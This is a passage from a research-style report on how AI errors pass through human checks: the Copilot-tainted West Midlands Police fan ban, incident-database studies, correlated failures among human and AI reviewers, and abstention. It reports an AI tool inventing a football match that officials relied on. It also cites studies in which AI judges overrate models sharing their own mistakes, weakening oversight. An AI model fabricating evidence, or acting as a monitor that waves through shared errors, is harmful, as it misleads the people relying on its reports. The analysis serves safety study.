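The report's errors also spread beyond the safety group. One officer told inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the report. In November the force repeated to MPs the claim that 500 to 600 fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities. Public statements after the ban focused on the visiting fans' behaviour, although the safety group had also discussed protests and wider disorder. Cooke attributed this imbalance to carelessness.

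Another check had failed to stop the force. Guildford had asked the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, to review the decision, and he told MPs that the unit supported it. He called the review independent, but the unit had been working with the force on the match. The unit completed its review on 21 October, before the written report existed.

### What the chief constable told MPs

On 1 December Guildford admitted to MPs that the reference to the West Ham match was false and attributed it to "social media scraping". When an MP suggested that the force had done an AI search, Guildford answered, "No, not at all." On 6 January he told them, "We do not use AI." According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he said that an officer had "basically Googled" Maccabi's previous matches. He learned about the Copilot search on 9 January, while the force was responding to the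 inspectorate, and wrote to correct his evidence three days later. Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* quotes him saying his earlier belief was "honestly held".

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But other people in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks before that. The committee criticised him for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. People who use a tool without permission have a reason not to mention it, but the official findings do not establish why this information took so long to reach him.

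The force's belief in its account of Amsterdam was harder to change. By 1 December the Dutch police had publicly disputed that account. Guildford told MPs that he believed his chief inspector and suspected that the Dutch police had come under a lot of local pressure. He treated the West Ham match as one mistake in an eight- or nine-page document whose main points still held. The factory supervisor reasoned in much the same way about the damp patch. The Dutch police's objection and the West Ham error should both have led the force to recheck the whole report.

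Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, was responsible for holding Guildford to account but did little to test this belief. He told MPs that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the force's version of events. The committee concluded that he had appeared to put defending Guildford first.

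Guildford has since retired. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings, and that Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

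### Whether Copilot caused the ban

After Guildford's admission, PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* reported that the force had made its decision "as result of a use of Microsoft Co Pilot". In Computing's account of the same letter, that phrase explains how one false detail, the West Ham match, arose, not why the force made its decision. In February, Harris (2026) reported the MPs' findings under a headline that also implied the AI error had caused the decision, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*.

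The invented match was not the safety group's reason for the ban, because it reached the group in the written report about a week after the decision. By the time the report arrived, Maccabi Tel Aviv had also announced that it would not take any tickets, as a minister recounted in a debate that appears in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*. The IOPC says the written report "underpinned" the ban, but that can be true only of the group's later reconsideration.

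Officers had known about the supposed match since September, so it could have influenced the force's own thinking. But the sentence in the report gives only the opponent, the competition and the date, not how the fans behaved. If police had thought the match important, they would probably have asked the Metropolitan Police about it.

Copilot's claims about Amsterdam are more likely to have influenced the decision. They concerned the events the force regarded as decisive, and some reached the group's chair six days before the ban. The police left the letter's inaccuracies out of their briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would still have had them in mind when they made their recommendation.

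However, the force had reached its view before it sent the letter. Guildford agreed with MPs that the information from the Dutch call was the "tipping point". By 9 October the chair was already asking the police to justify their preference for no away fans, and they sent the letter in reply.

Several of the errors may also have human explanations. Guildford said the figure of 5,000 officers was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about the total needed over three or four days. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but about a match in Paris. Lord Mann thought the police had added together two groups of fans in Amsterdam, 50 to 70 who were involved in the trouble with taxis and about 400 who were in a casino with a hostile crowd waiting outside. If he is right, the police counted hundreds of potential victims as attackers, although his figures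 add up to fewer than 500.

All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder or the visiting fans look worse. Simple carelessness would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. Cooke and the MPs both blamed confirmation bias, and the MPs found that the force had used evidence selectively to justify the ban. Neither found evidence that antisemitism was a motive. The pattern does not show which errors came from Copilot, because a model asked about violence by visiting fans may well exaggerate it too.

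The MPs' evidence on Copilot's role is confidential, and they did not specify which claims about Amsterdam Copilot had produced. Some of the statements they questioned in the letter, such as the deployment of 2,000 Dutch police and people being thrown into the river, also appear in Guildford's account of what the Dutch commanders had said. The chief inspector's original notes might have shown whether those claims came from the call. His email is weaker evidence because he typed it eight days later, on the day the chair asked for a clearer rationale, though the timing may be a coincidence.

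The Home Affairs Committee found that the case had seriously damaged trust in the police, particularly among Birmingham's Jewish community. AI probably caused only a small part of that damage. The force had failed to consult local Jewish representatives before recommending the ban, and it would have faced much of the same anger even if its report had been entirely accurate. Accurate evidence might also have led to the same decision, since the risk of disorder was real. Lord Mann was certain that police could have kept the fans safe by bringing them from London by coach.

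According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate's final report in September repeated the evidence that the West Ham match came from Copilot, and made recommendations on police use of AI. West Midlands Police says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work. That ban would not have prevented a misunderstanding on the call with Dutch police or the claim about 5,000 officers, and the use of Copilot in this case was already unauthorised.

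On this evidence, the force would probably have recommended the ban without Copilot, which mainly supplied material for a view that officers already held. The biggest uncertainty is when someone asked Copilot about Amsterdam, because neither the inspectorate nor the MPs have given a date. If it was before 1 October, officers may have gone into the Dutch call already expecting to hear about attacks on Muslims. Copilot would then have helped form their view as well as support it.

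## What incident databases and accident research show about the whole chain

The football ban is unusually well documented because inspectors and MPs could question the officers and read the force's documents. Most AI errors that become public are documented only in a few news stories. Several organisations collect these stories in databases, which, unlike a single case, might show how errors usually spread.

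### Where the incidents come from

Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that began in November 2020, if they supply sources, usually news articles. Its editors review the submissions. People also choose the entries in the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor that groups news reports automatically. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if the system could plausibly have led to harm.

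*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the three sources and used language models to remove hazards and merge duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. Each harmful event or continuing episode was counted once, however many people it affected, so police handcuffing one student by mistake counts the same as thousands of people losing their visas.

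Companies seldom report their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of the incidents with company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and found that the companies involved had reported only 33 there. The databases depend mostly on journalists, whose reports can come late. Where the researchers knew both dates, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and in a quarter of cases more than 485 days after. A rise in one year's incidents may therefore partly reflect harm that began the year before.

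### What a code leaves out

Researchers analyse thousands of incidents by labelling each one. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the articles about each incident, choose labels from a written codebook and quote a passage to support each label. On 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This shows that the model and the coder interpreted the articles similarly, but the articles may still be wrong or incomplete.

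One of their labels records where the harm first arose: in the system's own output, in people's use of it, or in society more widely. They attributed 1,107 incidents, or 58% of those they broke down this way, to the system's output. Under the codebook's rules, a wrong output that harmed the person it concerned belongs in that group whether it reached the person directly or passed through several officials who could each have stopped it. The 58% figure therefore does not show that the model is usually the main problem.

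The burst seal in the pump factory would probably get the same label. Another label records who stood between the system's act and the people harmed. Here it would probably be "human-in-the-loop", because people approved the schedule before anyone used it. This label is more informative, but it would also apply if the head of engineering had opened the manual and misread it. The codebook has no label for the fitter's report of a damp patch or for the supervisor's reply.

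Coding incidents by hand can also miss parts of the chain. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 1,331 incidents involving children and recorded only the failure closest to the harm in each. In one 2025 incident, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a robustness and reliability failure, which is a fault in the system. In their discussion, however, they call the model's error ordinary and blame the severity on the school's procedure for escalating an alert, which the code doesn't capture.

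### Different studies, different causes

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) comes closest to studying the whole chain. Hoffmann works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where researchers look for a "chain of harm" between the use of a system and its outcome. She derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents. Three are intentional: people design a system to do harm, misuse a harmless system, or attack a system. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failure, failure of human oversight, and "integration harm", which occurs when a system works as intended but does damage in its particular setting.

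Those incidents were not a random sample, so Hoffmann then applied the six categories to 200 incidents chosen at random. AI failure contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. An incident could have several mechanisms, so people may also have contributed to some of these 89. In another 48, the reports had too little detail for her to tell whether someone had misused a system or built it to do harm.

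A testing company used voice-comparison software to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Such a high flag rate should have made someone doubt the software, but apparently nobody looked at the results as a whole.

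Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably suffered from automation bias and from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But she says it is unclear whether they were trained to compare voices. If they couldn't tell the voices apart, a warning about bias would not have helped them. News reports rarely contain enough detail to choose between such explanations.

In Arkansas, an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients. People complained, but neither the agency nor its supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The Post Office handled complaints about Horizon in much the same way, although that case took far longer to come to light.

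Integration harm fits the six stages less well. After Chicago's police adopted a system that listens for gunshots, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, twice as many dispatches as before, and officers responded more slowly to emergency calls. The harm came from the time officers spent on alerts, and it could have occurred even if every alert had been correct.

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) attribute workplace AI incidents mostly to design. They started with all 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025. They used a language model to classify 286 of these as having happened at work, and could match 214 of the 286 to specific job tasks. They also asked 202 workers which traits they wanted in an AI system for each task, using 12 pairs of opposites such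 as imaginative or practical. They then used the language model to identify from the news reports which traits each system had shown, and to assess whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait.

By this method, a mismatch between how the AI system behaved and what workers wanted helped cause 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%. The most common mismatch was a system that gave basic answers when workers wanted precise ones. In legal work, systems were often imaginative when lawyers wanted them to be practical, for example by inventing court cases.

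The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly any wrong answer could count as insufficiently precise, so the method partly relabels errors as design faults. It also lacks a comparison with AI tools that caused no incident, which is the objection Perrow made to accident investigations. If 80% of all office tools were less precise than workers would like, about 80% of incidents would involve such tools even if imprecision had caused none of them.

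De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 74% of the mismatches to developers, although their own counts (293 out of 378) give 78%. They attributed a mismatch to developers whenever workers preferred one trait and a separate group of 197 American developers preferred the opposite. This is evidence that the two groups' preferences differ, but it does not show what the makers of the systems in these incidents had decided or why.

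The researchers also read a tenth of the incidents closely, which gives more information about the later stages. Amazon's automated system for managing delivery drivers dismissed people for delays that traffic or weather had caused. An engineer said the view inside the company was that the programme's "benefits far outweigh the collateral damage". By his account, the company knew about the wrong results and had decided to accept them. None of the 12 pairs of traits could capture this sign of institutional belief.

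Jiao and colleagues instead found that harm to children accompanied misuse, weak governance and unsuitable settings more often than defects in the model. They treat this finding as provisional because their two coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, and researchers usually want at least 0.80). The three studies used different samples and also different lists of possible causes, and each team could find only the causes on its list.

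### Counting over-reliance

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) tried to count incidents involving one stage of the chain, people relying on an AI system without adequate checking. They used three language models to classify 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database by title and description, and counted an incident only if all three models classified it as involving such reliance. 147 incidents, or 11%, met this standard.

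One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. The two sets of labels matched in 78 cases (kappa 0.53). The researcher agreed on 26 of the 37 incidents that the models had counted as over-reliance, and found another 11 among the 63 they had rejected. If those error rates held for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 would be correct, but the models would have missed about 208 others. The true share would then be about 23%, rather than 11%.

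That estimate is rough, partly because the paper describes the sample as half positive and half negative but reports 37 positives. Ibrahim and colleagues say the labels are suitable for describing trends but would need more checking to support stronger claims. Even a perfect count would show only how often database editors' summaries mention over-reliance. The same event might be summarised as "AI tool invents legal cases" or "lawyer files cases invented by AI", only the second of which mentions the lawyer.

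### What companies tell investors afterwards

One might expect an organisation that learns from an incident to change what it says about its risks. Allmendinger and colleagues tested roughly this. American law requires companies that file with the SEC to disclose risks that matter to investors. For each of the 1,901 incidents, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next regular filing.

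| What the company disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The risk type both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| The risk type only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| The risk type only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Incidents seldom led companies to make specific changes to their wording, even where they had already disclosed the risk. Of the 845 disclosures in the first row, companies left 378 unchanged, made only general changes to 368, and revised 23 to name the technology or harm involved. Companies also rarely added a new type of risk because of their own experience. Only 6% of 972 such additions came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the additions came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when many companies began to write about AI at the same time.

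This suggests, but only weakly, that organisations take little notice of contrary evidence. Lawyers write these passages for investors, and one misleading search result matters little to a company the size of Alphabet. A company may also fix a fault without changing its filings. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, although Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this and similar fixes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

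The organisations most relevant to the later stages are also hard to study this way. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC, so police forces, benefits agencies and small law firms are missing. Among companies that do file, suppliers of AI systems had disclosed the relevant risk before 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only used someone else's system. One possible reason is that companies that use AI include its risks in general warnings about defective products.

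### What accident investigators have that databases lack

The databases include some near misses, but only those that became public. If a clerk spots a wrong figure and corrects it, journalists have nothing to report. The databases are therefore a poor guide to which checks work. Hoffmann adds that press coverage favours striking events and topics people are already arguing about. A company's fame probably affects coverage too. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. They are large users of AI, but reporters are also more likely to write about Google than about a regional insurer.

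Nobody knows how many times people used AI over the same period either. Airlines record their flights and hours in the air, so investigators can work out an accident rate. An equivalent rate for AI would require at least the number of summaries, scores or actions of a given kind, which most organisations don't publish.

Aviation investigators can also get evidence that reporters cannot. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and witnesses, and airliners carry devices that record the flight and the cockpit conversation. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, its recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years. Investigators needed them to reconstruct how the crew had responded when the autopilot disconnected. Accounts from the first week could not have included this, and an AI incident database would often have only such early accounts to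 rely on.

Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report mistakes to a confidential scheme that NASA has run since 1976, with some protection from penalties. In England, health workers can report errors that reached no patient, and a law that took effect in 2023 gave a national investigator powers to enter premises and demand documents. Reporting is often voluntary and hospital staff report only some of their errors, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often errors happen. The reports can still describe how somebody caught an error.

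Accident research also has a longer record of what goes wrong inside organisations. Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons for AI from past disasters: organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush, discourage people from reporting bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility down to operators. Like Leveson, they think a chain of events is too simple to explain an accident.

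Some of their cases closely match the later stages. Boeing argued to regulators that a new flight control system on its 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, so approval on the tanker gave false assurance about the airliner. Silicon Valley Bank is an unusually clear example of institutional belief. An internal test showed that a rise in interest rates would damage the bank, but its risk department treated the warning as a fault in the test and changed the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

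Perrow's objection applies here too, because Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly. Their six lessons also overlap, since Chernobyl illustrates three of them. The lessons are therefore more useful as a list of conditions to look for than as estimates of how much each one contributes.

### The evidence for each stage

The table lists answers to the three questions about evidence (real cases, experiments and frequency) for each stage. The best evidence for different stages comes from very different settings. For instance, the reliance experiments tested students and doctors, while the fullest account of institutional belief concerns accounting software that did not use AI. Multiplying figures from such different sources would not give a sensible estimate of how often a wrong output ends in harm.

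| Stage | Documented in real cases? | Shown by experiment? | Frequency known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output failure | Yes, very often | Yes. Changing the prompt or removing a tool changes how models err | Partly. Tests give error rates for particular tasks, but few organisations measure their own |
| Formalisation | Yes, in detail for a few cases such as Deloitte's report | Partly. Relaying text through an AI model strips out doubts, but office staff may behave differently | No |
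| Approval | Yes, strongly, in court filings, Robodebt and the English tests | Little. A fault at a child welfare hotline gave a natural test, and staff there resisted some wrong scores | No. Courts' known cases are countable, but the number of AI-assisted filings is unknown |
| Reliance | Yes, including the Patriot shootings | Yes, strongly. Wrong advice lowers accuracy in several kinds of work | No. Researchers set the error rates in experiments, and the count of 147 incidents is unreliable |
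| Institutional belief | Yes, strongly, but the best cases involve older software | Only in individuals, over minutes or weeks | No |
| Operational harm | Yes, though AI's share of the blame is often disputed | Very little, since researchers can't ethically cause serious harm | No. The 9,001 incidents are only those that became public |
| The full sequence | Rarely. The football ban covers most of it, but the force would probably have sought the ban without AI | No. The experiments cover one or two stages each | No |

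## How several checks combine, with a worked calculation

Organisations rarely know how often errors get past each of their checks, but arithmetic can show how the checks would combine. Three reviewers who tend to miss the same errors protect an organisation much less than three who miss errors independently.

### The risk formula

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give a formula for the average loss from each decision an organisation makes with an AI system:

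E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P stands for a probability, E for an average and the vertical bar for "given". F is a failure, such as a false summary, so P(F) is the share of outputs that are wrong. H is harm and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. A rises when the system makes more decisions by itself, when people find the system harder to override, or when they take longer to notice failures. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a wrong output causes harm at that level of automation. S is severity, so E[S | H] is the average size of the loss when harm occurs.

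The middle term depends more on the organisation than on the model. Two factories could use the same AI system on the same manuals and get the same share of wrong summaries. If one checks every interval against the manual and the other types the summary straight into the schedule, far more of the errors will do harm in the second.

Srivastava and Sah imagine a lender that uses AI to process 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85% of failures go through, and the lender loses an average of $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers catch 85% of failures, it loses $225,000. The reviewers cost $100,000, so the lender is $950,000 a month better off with the same model.

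A catch rate of 85% is optimistic. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught only about 40% of hidden defects. At that rate the lender would lose $900,000 a month, but the reviewers would still be worth their cost.

An error has to pass every check before it does harm. With three checks, the chance of that is:

P(passes 1) × P(passes 2 | passed 1) × P(passes 3 | passed 1 and 2)

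If every error that gets through does harm, this product equals the middle term of the formula. If some are harmless, the middle term is smaller. The conditions after the bars matter because the only errors that reach the second check are those the first one missed, and those are probably harder to catch.

### Ten thousand documents

Suppose a company uses AI to draft 10,000 documents, and 2% of them, or 200, contain a serious error. Three people check each document in turn, and each check catches half of all such errors on average. If the checks are independent, an error that has passed one check is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Each check then halves the number of errors left, from 200 to 100, then 50, then 25.

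Now suppose that half the errors are obvious, such as a missing page, and each check catches 90% of them. The other half are plausible, such as the 4,000-hour interval, and each check catches only 10%. The average catch rate is still 50%, but about 73 errors get through.

| Checks | Obvious errors left | Plausible errors left | Total left | Total left if the checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
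| None | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| One | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 1 | 81 | 82 | 50 |
| Three | 0.1 | 72.9 | 73 | 25 |
| Four | 0 | 65.6 | 66 | 12.5 |
| Three, then one that opens the source | 0 | 14.6 | 15 | 5 |
| Only the one that opens the source | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The first check catches 50% of the errors that reach it, the second 18% and the third 11%. The third checker is as careful as her colleagues, and 73 errors remain after her check. A manager who saw only these percentages might think that she was careless or that hardly any errors were left.

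A fourth check of the same kind catches only about seven more errors. A check against the source that catches 80% of errors of either kind would catch 58 of the 73, leaving 15. Used alone, it would still leave fewer errors than four ordinary checks. It may take much longer per document, which matters to a reviewer who already has too many documents to review, but the company would need about 18 ordinary checks to get down to 15 errors.

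### Checks that fail for the same reason

A common-cause failure occurs when several checks fail for the same reason, so the holes in Reason's cheese slices line up more often than chance would predict. In the example, the common cause is that all three checkers read the document without its source. A shared deadline, a misleading briefing or a doubt that gets lost early on could have the same effect. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if software components fail to pass on a sign of uncertainty, human governance can't restore it later.

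Checkers can miss the same errors without influencing one another if some errors are harder to spot than others. Eckhardt and Lee developed this idea for software in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*. Let *m* be the chance that a check misses a particular error. Two similar checks both miss it with probability *m*². Averaged over all errors, this probability equals the square of the average *m* plus the variance of *m*, which measures how much *m* differs between errors. In the example, *m* is 0.1 for obvious errors and 0.9 for plausible ones, so its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.16. Two checks therefore both miss 0.25 + 0.16, or 41%, of the 200 errors, which is the 82 shown in the table.

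Some software engineers hoped to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran the 27 programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. Several students had made the same mistake, such as overlooking one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) that put three points on a straight line.

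In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger.

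Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that a vote among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91% across 224 programming problems. They estimated that this was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

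### A second AI model as reviewer

A second AI model can review the first one's work at low cost, but it may share the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

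A reviewer that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

Larger panels don't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Here *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed,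 they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Those figures probably make AI panels look worse than they would be on clear-cut questions, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and those people disagreed on many items. Even on items where at least 80% of them agreed, however, the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes. Unanimity was also informative, since the panel was wrong on 37% of the items where the models disagreed.

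In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared. People's errors also overlap, but apparently less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

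Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions, predictions or short judgements, whereas a reviewer at work has to find errors in a document. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested document review with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that an AI model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%, which still left 43% undetected. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

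Song's experiment is small, and other small tests have had mixed results. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from three companies missed different planted defects and together found them all. But *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that three AI reviewers of the same scientific paper tended to make overlapping criticisms, so the second and third often added little.

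A reviewing model from another company is probably worth having, but on this evidence it is more like the fourth ordinary check in the table than the check that involves opening the source. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which used AI agents to look for software defects, reports three cases where the agents unanimously accepted a wrong finding. Having agents argue against each finding exposed faulty reasoning, but detecting factual errors required testing the actual software.

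### What the calculation leaves out

The table's figures hold only if each checker works equally hard however many others there are. If a fourth check made everyone relax slightly, so that each person caught 7% of plausible errors instead of 10%, about 75 errors would get through, more than with three checks. The 7% is invented, but some engineers have planned to relax in this way. Knight and Leveson report arguments that each version of a program need not be as reliable if a vote among the versions would catch its errors, and even that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order.

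The calculation also covers a single batch, so it leaves out how past results change people's trust. Suppose a better model makes no obvious errors but just as many plausible ones. The error rate halves, from 200 to 100 in 10,000 documents, but 73 errors still get through. The checkers now catch 27 errors instead of 127. The company sees that the number caught has fallen by nearly 80% and may decide it can safely drop a check. If it does, 81 errors will get through, more than before the model improved.

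This example also shows a weakness in the formula. Srivastava and Sah assume that an organisation can reduce the error rate and the chance that an error does harm independently. Here the better model halved the error rate but raised an error's chance of getting through from 37% to 73%, although the checkers had changed nothing. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge another link between the two, since automation may itself discourage testing.

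The inputs are also hard to obtain. Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after new software reactivated old code. They use the size of the loss to infer a 98% chance that the deployment would fail. But a single loss can't establish a probability, because the firm could have lost the same amount if the chance had been 1%. Srivastava and Sah accept that proper estimates would require the number of deployments, records of near misses, and the level of automation in each incident, which most incident databases don't record.

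The overlap between checks is especially hard to measure. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of work on redundant software, found clear evidence that using different versions helps but no agreement on how much. An organisation could have two people check the same documents separately and compare their results. In the worked example, each would find 100 errors, and 82 of these would be the same. If the organisation assumed that the checks were independent, it would infer from this overlap that each person catches 82% of all errors, which would put the total at about 122. Since the two people together found 118, it would conclude that they had missed about four errors, when they had actually missed 82.

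## Which measures interrupt the chain, and how well they work

The pump factory could have stopped the wrong interval at any stage. The AI system could have avoided giving a single figure, the planner could have typed a page number beside the interval, and the fitter who reported the damp patch could have had the authority to shut the pump down. Many organisations already use measures like these, but the best tests of them have mostly been done in laboratories, where some sensible-sounding measures have performed badly.

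### Declining to answer, or showing doubt

An error is easiest to stop before anyone has copied it. One way to do this is for an AI system to abstain, which means declining to answer when it would probably be wrong. Developers have mostly trained systems to answer everything, as Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Many tests encourage this by scoring a wrong answer the same as no answer. If both score zero and a right answer scores one point, a model should guess even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. The same criticism appears in the title of a *Nature* paper from April 2026, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations", which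 *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) cites.

A company can set its own threshold in the same way. If a clerk takes 10 minutes to handle a question the system declines, and a wrong answer takes 40 minutes to correct, the system should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If correcting a wrong answer takes 1,000 minutes, the threshold rises to 99%.

A simple instruction to abstain can greatly reduce hallucinations. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined such an instruction with a software gate, and three older models then hallucinated on 0% to 4% of 50 test questions. The instruction alone reduced the rate to zero for two of the models, so the gate added little. Models do worse when they have to detect that something is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from sets of clinical options but let models choose "insufficient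 information". GPT-4o did best but chose that option only 38% of the time. GPT-5 picked a wrong answer in 81% of cases. Newer models differ widely, as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 showed.

Abstention also changes how people treat the answers they get. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, participants made personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. Some had one that always gave advice, and others had one that was presented as selective and gave no advice on some decisions, which the researchers had picked at random. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the selective adviser's recommendations, apparently because they had fewer to weigh against their own opinions. People who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept fewer. The advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether the confident group would also have accepted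 more bad advice.

The option to abstain would probably not have saved the pump, because the model had found a real figure in the manual and nothing obvious marked the question as unanswerable.

A system can instead answer everything and show how confident it is, so that people check the doubtful answers first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and staff have time to check the 200 with the lowest confidence. If confidence is a good guide to correctness, those 200 could include nearly all of the wrong answers. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, they will include about ten. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer models' confidence predicted their mistakes no better than older models' confidence did. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, reliable confidence figures are also harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems. The best evidence for showing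 confidence is the trial in which accuracy ratings beside the model's recommendations raised doctors' scores.

### Keeping the source attached

When the planner typed 4,000 into the schedule, she could have marked it as AI-derived and added the model, the date and the page of the manual. This might take a minute per figure. After the seal burst, the factory could have searched for the mark and found the same figure in the budget and at the sister factory.

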